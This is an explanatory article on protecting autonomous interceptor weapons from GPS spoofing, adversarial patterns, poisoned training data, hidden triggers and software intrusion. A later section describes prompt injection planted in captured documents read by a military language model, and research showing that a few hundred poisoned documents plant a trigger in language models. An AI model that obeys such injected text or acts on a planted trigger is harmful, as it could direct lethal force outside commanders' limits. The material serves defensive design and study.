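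The clearest case of a diverted weapon causing damage in a third country came on 7 May 2026, when two Ukrainian drones meant for targets in Russia crossed into Latvia and struck a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and hurt nobody. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, acknowledged that the drones were Ukrainian and said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvia's defence minister lost his post. Drones had already come down in all three Baltic states in March, and one had hit a power station's chimney.

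Sybiha's explanation is plausible, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Russia. In November Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that Russian systems in the Kaliningrad region were jamming and spoofing GPS and affecting the routes of Ukrainian attack drones. A week later at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026). Whether Russia chose the depot is much less clear. Steering a drone onto a particular building takes the fine control that the Texas team found so difficult, whereas a crude error is enough to push one away from a Russian port. Incidents in NATO countries also show only part of the problem, because a crash in a Russian forest may never become public.

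### Signals that are harder to forge

Military GPS signals use patterns that depend on a secret key. An adversary without the key cannot generate the pattern in advance, and a receiver that has the key rejects anything else. But a strong enough jammer can still drown out the signal, and an adversary can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them a moment later, which makes the measured distances wrong. The keys need the same care as those for orders, so an army that buys cheap drones by the ten thousand may prefer civil receivers.

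Civil users have had a partial alternative since July 2025, when the European Union's Galileo satellites began an operational authentication service. Each satellite sends its navigation data with a short code calculated from the data and a secret key. About half a minute later it reveals the key, which the receiver uses to check the code. By then the key is no use to a forger, because the satellite has moved on to the next one. A digital signature shows that the whole series of keys came from the system's operators.

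The service proves that the satellites' orbit and clock data are genuine, but not when the signal left the satellite. Because the receiver calculates distance from the signal's delay, a rebroadcast signal can still pass the check and make that distance wrong. The receiver also needs a clock that is already roughly right, since otherwise it cannot tell whether a key was still secret when the message arrived.

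An array of several small antennas offers protection that does not depend on keys. Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while a jammer or spoofer is usually in one place near the ground. The array can combine its antennas' outputs to cancel signals from one direction, and it can raise an alarm if all the "satellites" appear to be in the same direction. Several transmitters in different places can overwhelm a small array. The extra antennas and electronics also add weight and cost, which are harder to justify on a small single-use drone than on a large missile.

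Shepard and his co-authors concluded in 2012 that no defence was foolproof and none was quick, easy and cheap. They proposed calling a navigation system spoof-resistant if it either detected or was unaffected by each of four standard laboratory attacks. This would be a usable acceptance criterion for a contract, though it covers only those four attacks.

### Inertial sensors, clocks and maps

Inertial sensors cannot be spoofed by radio, because they receive nothing from outside. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns. Starting from a known position, the weapon adds up its movements to calculate where it is now. The weakness is that it adds up the errors too. If an accelerometer has a constant, uncorrected error (a bias) of *b*, the error in speed after a time *t* is *bt*, and the error in position is

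½*bt*².

For a bias of one thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, *b* is about 0.0098 metres per second squared. The position error grows with the square of time, reaching about 18 m after one minute and 440 m after five. Faulty gyroscopes increase the error further, because a weapon that misjudges its tilt counts part of gravity as forward acceleration.

Drones and missiles that lose satellite navigation fall back on inertial sensors, according to members of a Ukrainian electronic warfare unit cited in *How the Lima EW system helps protect Kyiv from Russian missiles* (Shulman, 2026). Some of these weapons then wander or fly in circles until they run out of fuel or someone shoots them down.

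Time is much easier to protect than position. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only 36 milliseconds in half an hour and less than two seconds in a day. The crew can set the interceptor's clock through a cable, after which the interceptor does not need satellite time to determine whether a 30-minute window is open. It can also reject any outside signal that would change the clock by more than a few seconds. Limits on time are therefore considerably more secure than limits on area, provided the designers give the interceptor its own clock instead of copying the time from the satellite receiver.

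A weapon can correct inertial drift without satellites by comparing the ground below with a stored map. Cruise missiles have done this for decades, using a radar altimeter to measure the rise and fall of the terrain and a computer to look for the same profile on a map. Other weapons match camera pictures with stored images. Russia has fitted some Geran drones with a system of this kind that uses Google map imagery (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says that two zones of electronic interference over Kyiv block drones guided by satellite or radio, but autonomous drones still reach the city.

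Matching the ground to a stored map works badly over water, snow and flat farmland, and image matching is also less reliable in fog or after bombing has changed the landscape. An intruder could alter the stored map, so it belongs in the signed manifest along with the software and the target library. New defences may not stay effective for long. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington says in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026).

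### The consistency test

A weapon with several sources of position can check them against each other. Before each satellite reading, the software predicts from the inertial sensors what the reading should be. Let *ν* (the Greek letter nu) be the difference between the reading and the prediction, written as a column of numbers with one for each direction. The software accepts the reading if

*ν*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*ν* ≤ *γ*.

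Here *S* is a matrix, a square table of numbers, that describes how large these differences normally are and how errors in different directions vary together. (It is unrelated to *S(c)*, the set of situations that permit force.) *S*⁻¹ is its inverse, *ν*ᵀ is the column *ν* written as a row, and *γ* (gamma) is a threshold that the designers choose. The product *ν*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*ν* is a single number, which is large when the disagreement is large compared with normal errors.

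Suppose the weapon checks two horizontal directions, and the normal errors in each are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 m. The formula then reduces to (*ν*₁/10)² + (*ν*₂/10)². If the reading is 30 m too far east and 40 m too far north, the result is 9 + 16 = 25.

Whether 25 should trigger an alarm depends on how many false alarms the crew will tolerate. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a genuine reading exceeds a threshold *γ* is *e*^(−*γ*/2). A threshold of 9.2 makes this 1 in 100. With one check per second, a 30-minute window contains 1,800 checks, so the crew would get about 18 false alarms per window and would probably start to ignore them. A threshold of 27.6 reduces the chance to one in a million, or about one false alarm in 550 windows, but it also accepts any disagreement up to about 53 m, including the one above.

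A test that rarely raises false alarms has to tolerate small errors. It measures only the size of the disagreement between a reading and the software's prediction, so it can't distinguish a small error introduced by an adversary from an ordinary one. These errors can add up, because navigation software normally uses each accepted reading to correct its own estimate, which it then uses to make the next prediction. Designers can limit this by keeping a second estimate that satellite readings never correct and comparing the two over several minutes.

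However, the second estimate drifts, and so does the ordinary one when satellite signals are missing, so the software has to enlarge *S* to allow for the drift. After five minutes of jamming, it can no longer reject a satellite reading that is 440 m from the predicted position. The first signal to return after an outage therefore deserves the most suspicion, and a cautiously designed weapon would check it against a map or radar before relying on it.

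### What drift does to a 5 km boundary

The base can avoid much of this trouble because its launcher does not move. Surveyors can measure the launcher's position once, and the base's radar can measure a target's distance directly, without satellites. But the small drones the launcher fires do move, and they must know where they are to stay within the limits.

A drone without satellite signals can allow for drift by holding fire unless the estimated distance to the target plus its own possible error is at most 5 km. With the accelerometer above, the boundary shrinks like this:

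| Time since the last trusted position | Possible error | Greatest estimated distance at which it may engage | Share of the area it can still defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 4.98 km | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 440 m | 4.56 km | 83% |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 3.2 km | 42% |

If the drone flies straight from the launcher to a target at the edge of the area, at 180 km/h, the trip takes 100 seconds and the drift is about 49 m. A margin of 100 m would cover this drift and ordinary measurement errors of 50 m, but would shrink the defended area by about 4 per cent. For such short flights, leaving out the satellite receiver may be safest. But a drone that circles for ten minutes while it waits for targets needs some other way to correct its position.

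A simpler rule is that the drone must stop engaging when its position error could exceed a limit chosen by the designers. If the limit is 100 m, the drone reaches it 143 seconds after losing its last trusted position, so an enemy can disarm it by jamming satellite signals for that long. An accelerometer with a tenth of the bias extends this only to about seven and a half minutes, because the error grows with the square of the time. The shrinking boundary is harder to exploit because the drone keeps defending the area closest to the base, where a missed attacker would do the most harm.

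Both rules fail if the drone relies on its satellite receiver to report how uncertain its position is. A spoofed receiver may report an accuracy of 3 m when the position it gives is wrong by 3 km. The drone has to estimate the uncertainty by comparing independent sources, and the component that enforces the boundary needs access to more than one of them.

A drone that stops because it is lost also cannot reliably fly home. The Department of Defense's directive would have it end the engagement or ask an operator. The operator may well know the drone's position better than the drone does, because the base's radar can locate it. If the command link works, the base can send the drone its true position in a signed message. If the link has failed too, the drone should make its warhead safe before it comes down.

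## Protecting target recognition from deception and tampering

An interceptor with genuine orders, an accurate position and a good clock will still shoot down the wrong aircraft if its recognition model mislabels one. Suppose its commander has permitted it to fire only at fixed-wing drones. The model learned that category from examples, not from a definition written in the software, so what it learned may differ from what the commander meant. An adversary can search for those differences or, with access to the training examples, create them.

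### How an image becomes a class and a score

The camera gives the model a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 in total. The model multiplies and adds these values through many layers, using its weights, and ends with one raw number *z* for each class it knows. A formula called softmax converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1:

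score of class *i* = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / (the sum of *e*^(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*).

Suppose the raw numbers are 4 for "fixed-wing drone", 2 for "bird" and 1 for "crewed aircraft". The scores are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the designers require a score of at least 0.8, the interceptor treats the object as a fixed-wing drone.

During training, engineers show the model thousands of labelled images, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the correct class scores higher. This produces a boundary between the images the model labels as fixed-wing drones and all others. An inspector can read the 5 km radius and compare it with the order, but the class boundary is not written down anywhere. It depends on millions of weights, so in practice an inspector can only try images and see how the model labels them. Topcu and colleagues called the lack of clear, usable requirements for autonomous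 systems a significant bottleneck for verification, and a learned class is a good example of this problem.

People can also misread the score as the probability that the label is right. The scores for the classes the model was trained on must add up to 1, so a weather balloon will get one of those labels even if none of them is "balloon". "Fixed-wing drone" may get a high score because the other classes fit even worse.

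### Decoys, calculated patterns and corrupted training

An adversary can deceive the model from outside or tamper with it before the battle. It can also fail with no adversary involved.

| Cause of the wrong label | What the adversary changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Builds an object that resembles a target | A cheap drone without a warhead draws fire |
| Camouflage | Makes a real target harder to see | A drone's paint blends into the sky |
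| Adversarial example | Adds a pattern calculated to exploit the model | The model labels a patterned drone as a bird |
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the training data | The model learns to label some crewed aircraft as drones |
| Hidden trigger | Corrupts the training data so that one pattern changes the label | The model works normally until it sees a marked object |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Nothing | Smoke or a new type of aircraft confuses the model |

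Making decoys requires no knowledge of machine learning, and decoys deceive people too. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The decoys that Russia launches among its Shahed-type drones would make the interceptor waste ammunition, but they are fixed-wing drones themselves, so shooting at them would not break the commander's limits. Attacking a wooden rocket launcher would break a limit of "rocket launchers only". This would be harmless in an empty field, but it may kill people if the decoy is beside a house.

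Camouflage still works against AI to some extent. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, Dr Schwegmann says AI systems struggle with heavily concealed or partly hidden objects, and with objects in the wrong context. Saab sells camouflage, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

An adversarial example works differently, because its pattern may hide nothing from a human observer. With 150,528 input values, changes too small to notice can add up. If the change to each value raised the raw number for "bird" by 0.00002, together the changes would raise it by about 3. In the example above, "bird" would go from 2 to about 5 and overtake "fixed-wing drone" at 4. Real models are more complicated than this sum, but researchers have produced the effect many times. In 2019 the Swedish researcher Joel Brynielsson showed, in *AI Security and Insecurity*, how a standard image classifier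 could be made to label a minivan as a dog. In 2017 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. MIT Technology Review asked how similar techniques might affect attack drones.

The turtle illustrates the more dangerous kind of deception for engagement limits, because an adversary who wants a weapon to fire outside its limits usually has to make a forbidden object look like a permitted one. Most research on military targets studies how to hide an object instead. If the model labels an attacking drone as a bird, the drone may hit the base, but the interceptor has not fired at anything it shouldn't. Disguising an airliner with a printed pattern is hard, since someone would have to attach the pattern to it, but tampering with the training data needs no access to the airliner. Hiding an object can still break a limit that depends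 on something being absent, such as "no civilian vehicles within 100 m". If an adversary hides a bus from that check, the weapon may fire when it shouldn't.

According to *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, an article on countermeasures against AI, deceiving an enemy's weapon is generally a lawful ruse of war, although perfidy and human shielding are prohibited. Such deception does not reduce the attacker's duties to distinguish targets and take precautions, so a commander has to expect it.

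### Printed patterns on cars and model vehicles

The strongest recent evidence about physical patterns comes from overhead images of vehicles. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patterns calculated with full knowledge of the detection model. They placed the patterns on or around three real cars and filmed the cars from about 40 m and 60 m up, in more than 7,000 frames. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level.

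Lower confidence doesn't necessarily make the detector miss the car. The results also varied with location and light, and computer tests predicted them poorly. When Woo and Lee inserted the patterns digitally, those around the car reduced confidence most, but outdoors the patterns on the roof generally worked better.

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured a printed pattern's success by whether the detector lost the vehicle. They attached the pattern to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to the heights in their simulations. The pattern failed in all 21 pairs of photographs taken at these distances. If its true success rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.867²¹), so the researchers gave 13.3 per cent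 as an upper bound. The test therefore could not rule out the 12.1 per cent success rate that their simulation had predicted. The 21 pairs came from only seven poses, and if only the poses count as independent attempts, the same calculation gives a weaker bound of about 35 per cent.

Both teams found that covering part of a vehicle with anything causes errors. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 56 to 20 per cent when they put a random pattern on the roof, and to 6 per cent with a calculated one. Shrestha and his co-authors found that adding an object of the same size accounted for half to nine-tenths of the attack's raw success against their detectors. A study that omits this comparison can make a calculated pattern look far more effective than it is.

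Attacks succeeded much more often when the adversary knew more. In one simulation, Shrestha and colleagues calculated a separate pattern for each of 24 images and fooled the model every time. A single printable pattern meant to work on every vehicle succeeded in 42 per cent of the same images. *SAIPAS* (2025) reports a similar result from simulated physical attacks on a model that identifies targets in radar images. The attack succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time when the adversary knew the viewing angles, and 37.0 per cent when the adversary had prepared with views 90 degrees apart. In battle, the adversary rarely knows exactly how a weapon will approach. That uncertainty helps the defender but is a poor sole defence, because a fixed launcher or a predictable patrol route removes much of it.

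None of these attacks faced a defence designed to stop it, so the results describe unprotected models.

### Poisoned training data

In 2023 researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) reported on how an adversary could deceive military AI. According to ETN's *Armeijan tekoälyjärjestelmiä voidaan hakkeroida*, a Finnish summary, they poisoned training images so that a classifier mistook some tanks for cars. The attack worked partly because a saboteur can guess roughly what kind of model the military uses, and because anyone can download the large image collections that developers train on. The researchers saw few signs of such attacks in practice, but expected them to become a problem as militaries used more AI.

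In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested how much training data an adversary would need to poison. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the images and changed the labels to "military truck", so that the patch would act as a hidden trigger. They then trained two widely used detection models on the altered dataset.

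| Share of training images poisoned | Trigger's success rate | Accuracy on clean images (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94–95% |
| 20% (one model only) | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86% |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77% |

The F1 score combines missed objects and false alarms, and 100 per cent is perfect. A trigger is most useful to an adversary if the model otherwise works normally and passes its tests. The model became visibly worse as the trigger became more reliable, so ordinary testing would probably have exposed the attack. In many cases, the models also mislabelled clean images as trucks about as often as images with the patch, so some of the attack's apparent success came from general damage caused by the false labels. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one attack on a small set of images. The same attack had worked better on larger civilian collections, and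 an adversary might develop a subtler one.

The TNO team also built a filter to find poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder has learned from normal pictures, it reconstructs unusual patches badly, and the filter flags images with a large error in any one area. On the military images, the filter scored a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best existing method tested.

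Such a filter would still flag many harmless pictures. Suppose an adversary has poisoned 100 of 100,000 images, and the filter catches 90 per cent of the poisoned images but also flags 10 per cent of the clean ones. It would flag 90 poisoned images and 9,990 clean ones. A person could check all of these in about 28 hours at ten seconds each, which is practical for a weapon, but would catch only poisoning that people can see.

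The supplier needs to control where the training data comes from. It can record the source of every image, keep hashes so that nobody can replace one unnoticed, and have a second person relabel a random sample. The military should test the model on images that its own staff collected and that the supplier never saw. If the supplier started from a public model, as developers often do to save time and data, the model's weights may already be poisoned, and inspecting the military's own images won't reveal it. Signing the finished model file protects it only from later changes.

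### Adversarial training and refusal

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Let *f* be the model with weights *θ*, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *δ* a change to the image. Let *L* measure how wrong the model's answer is. Ordinary training chooses weights that make the average of *L* small for unaltered images. Adversarial training instead looks for

the weights *θ* that minimise the average of max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*),

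where the maximum covers every change *δ* that the designers consider possible. The training program repeatedly searches for the change that harms the model most and then adjusts the weights to resist it. This is among the best-tested defences against small digital changes. However, it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and it prepares the model only for the kinds of change that the designers included. A model trained against faint noise may still fail when it sees a bold printed pattern.

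Designers can also program a weapon to leave an object unclassified. If they raise the required score from 0.8 to 0.95, the interceptor will not fire at the object that scored 0.84. A separate program can compare the object with the training examples and reject it if none are similar. This helps with the weather balloon and with new types of aircraft. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that AI systems can be highly reliable in particular contexts without being good at recognising which context they are in.

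Refusal is weaker against an adversary, who can keep adjusting a pattern until the wrong class gets a high score. An adversary can also provoke refusals deliberately by building drones that look strange enough to make the interceptor hold fire. The base needs a plan for rejected objects, such as passing them to a person with a second camera, but on a 100-second approach that person may have time for only one or two.

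### What certified robustness guarantees

The evidence for most defences is that known attacks have failed against them. Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. The computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and chooses the most common label.

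Let *σ* (sigma) be the standard deviation of the noise, *pA* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and *pB* the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winning label cannot change as long as the adversary's change to the image is smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ(*u*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *u*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Brightness values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all of them.

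The formula comes from the worst case for a change of size *d*, which shifts every noisy copy by *d*. In that case, the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/*σ*) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pB*) + *d*/*σ*). The two are equal when *d* = *R*, so the winner stays ahead for any change smaller than *R*.

With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(*pA*) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*pB*) about −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If an adversary spread a change of that size evenly over all 150,528 values, each would change by 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A printed patch that covers 1,000 pixels, about 2 per cent of the image, and changes each of their 3,000 values by 0.3 has a size of 0.3 × √3,000, or about 16. This is more than 25 times *R*, so the guarantee does not apply. Turning the aircraft or changing the light can also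 change the image by far more than the guarantee allows.

The guarantee also does not show that the label was right. If the model mistakes an airliner for a drone in 90 per cent of noisy copies, the method certifies that small changes to the image will not correct the label. Computers can only estimate *pA* and *pB* from samples, so the result holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 per cent. More noise increases *σ* but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers *pA*. Sampling also takes time. If the interceptor needs a millisecond for each of 1,000 noisy copies, an attacking drone travelling at 50 m/s flies 50 m before the interceptor has an answer.

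Another kind of certificate fits patches better. The computer covers one region of the picture after another and classifies each covered version. The regions overlap so that any patch up to a chosen size is completely hidden in at least one version. If the computer labels every version "fixed-wing drone", the patch cannot have caused that label, because at least one version does not show the patch. An adversary could still use a larger patch, several patches or a repainted aircraft. At long range, covering part of the picture may hide the whole target.

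### Combining different sensors

A pattern that deceives a camera may have no effect on radar. Together, the two sensors can also measure things that neither can measure well alone, such as an object's width. If an object appears one milliradian wide to the camera and the radar puts it at 4 km, it is about 4 m across. A light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan would look almost three times as wide at that distance, regardless of any pattern printed on it.

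The benefit depends on how the software combines the results. Suppose an adversary can deceive the camera in 20 per cent of attempts and the radar, independently, in 10 per cent. If both must agree before the interceptor fires, a forbidden object passes as a drone in 2 per cent of attempts. But an attacking drone needs to deceive only one of them to prevent a shot, and at the same rates it would succeed 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Requiring agreement therefore suits a weapon near an airport better than one that defends a ship at sea.

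Some systems feed all the sensor data into a single model. This model may be more accurate in ordinary use, but it can learn to rely mostly on the camera, so a pattern that deceives the camera also deceives the model. Testers can check for this reliance by giving the model contradictory data, such as a camera image of a drone with the radar echo of an airliner.

### The GARD and SABER programmes

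The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to address these problems. At the launch, it described researchers as increasingly pessimistic and said that effective defences might prove much harder to develop than new attacks, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019). GARD produced Armory, a public testbed where researchers can try their defences against known attacks in adjustable scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers both deceptive inputs and poisoning (DARPA, 2021). In March 2024 a senior official said that DARPA had handed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

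These tools make it easier to compare defences, but the comparisons take place mostly on computers. According to DARPA's page on the successor programme, *SABER*, researchers usually test such attacks in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, and the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is building a red team to attack complete systems in the field. It plans to test self-driving ground vehicles for nine months and then drones, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Nathaniel Bastian, its programme manager, said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. The testers must consider effects on several sensors, including thermal cameras and lidar, which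 measures distance with laser light. They will also receive different amounts of information about the systems they attack (DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025). That should help show how much an adversary gains from inside knowledge, which made a large difference in the simulations.

The results so far are mostly contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million in February, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May. Kitware's work runs for two years and includes field tests, so the most important evidence for weapons may not arrive before 2028.

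### Language models that propose targets or plans

Armed forces are also trying out language models, which can summarise reports and draft plans. Nordic Defence Sector's *AI can support military planning* reported that FOI built one for tactical planning and tested it in two studies with 71 participants. The participants found its answers slow to verify, and it handled maps poorly.

Unlike an image classifier, a language model receives its developers' instructions and the material it analyses as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to keep them apart. Text in a report can therefore act as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text planted in a web page could redirect applications that read it. If the base uses a language model to read incoming intelligence and suggest new limits for the interceptor, an enemy who expects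 a document to be captured could include an instruction to treat an air corridor as closed to civilian traffic. The model might act on this instruction, even though an analyst would recognise that the enemy wrote it.

Signatures offer little protection here, because an honest intelligence officer may have signed and forwarded the report containing the hostile sentence. Developers can train models to ignore such text and can filter it out, which blocks many attempts but is not guaranteed to block them all. Adversaries can also tamper with training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but the finding suggests that an adversary may not need to corrupt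 a large share of a training set.

It is safer to restrict what the model's answer can do. The base could let the model choose only among objects the radar is already tracking and require its answer in a fixed form, such as a track number and a time. An ordinary program can then compare the answer with the commander's signed limits and reject anything outside them. A commander has to sign any new limits the model proposes before they take effect.

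These restrictions do not help when a harmful proposal lies within the limits. A manipulated model could direct every interceptor at decoys, or leave a medical flight out of its summary. Someone would have to read the original reports to notice the omission, and the model was supposed to save them that work. If answers are slow to verify, as FOI's participants found, officers under pressure will probably verify fewer of them.

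### Whether deception is manageable

Danks argued that weapons this complex will almost certainly always have weaknesses, however strong their cybersecurity. In his view, the most designers can do is make deception too difficult to be worth an adversary's effort. The history of decoys supports him, since armies have deceived each other's human observers for centuries and can now try to deceive the machines as well.

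Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American think tank, were more optimistic about the calculated kind of deception. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, they found that many attacks meant to hide objects were infeasible in military operations because they required too much knowledge or impractical means of delivery, and that older techniques could be cheaper. They also concluded that combining different types of sensor reduces the risk further. The failure of the printed pattern on model vehicles fits this view, although Woo and Lee's outdoor results show that some patterns survive printing and distance.

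The two positions are compatible, because an attack can be possible in principle but take too much effort to be common. How much effort is too much depends on the reward. Few enemies would spend months on a pattern that hides one truck, but the same work would be worthwhile if the pattern fooled 10,000 weapons that shared a model. Keeping the model secret also helps less once the enemy has captured a weapon that uses it.

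Narrow target classes help most when permitted and forbidden targets differ in some measurable way. For the interceptor, designers could define a fixed-wing drone as an object less than 4 m wide that flies at between 120 and 250 km/h, and require both measurements as well as the model's label. An airliner cannot meet that definition whatever pattern it carries, although the base's own surveillance drone still can. A weapon that targets military trucks in a town lacks this advantage, because a military truck and a delivery truck may have the same size, speed and heat. RAND's findings are also less reassuring there, because they concern objects that a model fails to detect, while the danger to people in the delivery truck is that a model detects a target where there is none.

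## Isolating and proving the onboard software

The program that compares each target with the commander's limits is a small part of the interceptor's software. It runs beside camera and radio drivers, navigation code and the recognition model, which together may total a million lines or more. An intruder who exploits a flaw in any of that code may be able to rewrite the stored radius or send a release command that skips the comparison, even if every order was validly signed and the software passed secure boot. Engineers can make this much harder by separating the programs from each other and proving that the most important ones do what they should.

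### Data buses that trust every device

A weapon usually contains several computers. One may run the mission and another control flight, while smaller ones operate the sensors, the radio and the launcher. They exchange data over a bus, a shared set of wires. Many military aircraft and weapons still use MIL-STD-1553, an American bus standard from 1973. On this bus, one computer, the bus controller, sends commands to as many as 31 other devices, and each device acts on any valid command that carries its address.

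The standard protects messages against electrical noise and damage. Each word on the bus has 16 bits of content and a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect a single flipped bit. Aircraft also usually carry a spare cable in case one is damaged. But the receiver cannot tell which device sent a command. A compromised device that imitates the controller can calculate correct parity bits too, and it is usually connected to both cables.

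This trust was reasonable when every device came from a known factory and nothing on the bus had a link to the outside world. Now a radio or a maintenance laptop may provide one. Signatures are hard to add because a message carries at most 32 words of content, or 512 bits, and a compact modern signature would fill all of it. Shorter codes based on shared secret keys would fit, but every device would need a key and probably new electronics.

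Researchers have studied the same weakness more openly in cars. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, recount that in 2010 a team led by Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found that all the buses in a car were connected, and that anyone who reached one of its computers could replace the software on the others. A year later the team did this without touching the car. One of their four routes was a doctored song that played normally on a PC but ran the researchers' code on the car's CD player.

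### How a camera flaw could reach the launcher

Suppose the interceptor's camera driver sets aside memory for a picture of 150,528 values. If it accepts a longer picture without checking the length, the extra values overwrite whatever comes next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. On a computer that does not keep its programs' memory separate, that could be the radius set by the commander or part of the decision program.

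The driver's mistake is in its parser, the code that reads outside data and arranges it in memory. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) links roughly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a major public list to parsing. A weapon parses almost everything it receives, including orders, radar data, maps and software updates.

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, had no effective separation between its onboard computers. Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it. But according to DARPA, a red team quickly got into its computer system, moved from there to the flight-control computer and took over the whole aircraft.

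### Separating the programs

Most processors contain hardware that checks every attempt by a program to read or write memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, configures this hardware with the memory each program may use. If a camera driver runs as a separate program and writes past the end of its own area, the hardware blocks it. However, a kernel such as Linux contains millions of lines of code, including most of its drivers, and all of that code has full access to memory, so a flaw in a Linux camera driver can be a flaw in the kernel itself.

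A microkernel contains only the functions that need full access and runs drivers as ordinary programs. A separation kernel puts programs in partitions that can communicate only through channels the designers have approved. Both let designers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each program only the access its task requires.

Suppose the interceptor runs seven programs: four drivers (for the camera, radar, radio and navigation receiver), the recognition model, the decision program and the launcher control. If each could affect all the others, there would be 7 × 6 = 42 one-way channels between them, but the interceptor needs only seven of these.

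| Program | What it may send | What an intruder inside it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar drivers | Images and radar data to the recognition model | Supply false images or data |
| Recognition model | Labels and locations to the decision program | Mislabel or misplace objects |
| Navigation driver | Positions to the decision program | Supply a false position |
| Radio driver | Signed orders to the decision program | Block orders and aborts |
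| Decision program | Release commands to the launcher control, reports to the radio driver | Fire outside the limits |
| Launcher control | Nothing to the other programs | Fire outside the limits |

An intruder in the camera driver can deceive the interceptor, as a printed pattern might, so the interceptor still needs a second sensor. But the intruder can no longer alter the limits or operate the launcher directly. Only the last two programs can do that, and designers can keep both small.

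The kernel also has to divide processing time among programs. Otherwise a hijacked camera driver could keep the processor so busy that the decision program never handled an abort. Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are also dangerous, because the usual memory checks don't apply to them. Cameras often do this to save time, so the interceptor needs additional hardware that confines each device to its own area of memory.

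A kernel can separate programs on one computer, but it cannot stop a hostile device elsewhere on a shared bus. Designers can put a gateway between the device and the bus, a small computer that passes only messages on a fixed list. A gateway between a new camera and an old bus could let the camera report its status on request and block anything that looks like a command. This avoids replacing every device on the bus. The gateway adds a little delay, though, and its parser must be sound because every hostile message will go through it.

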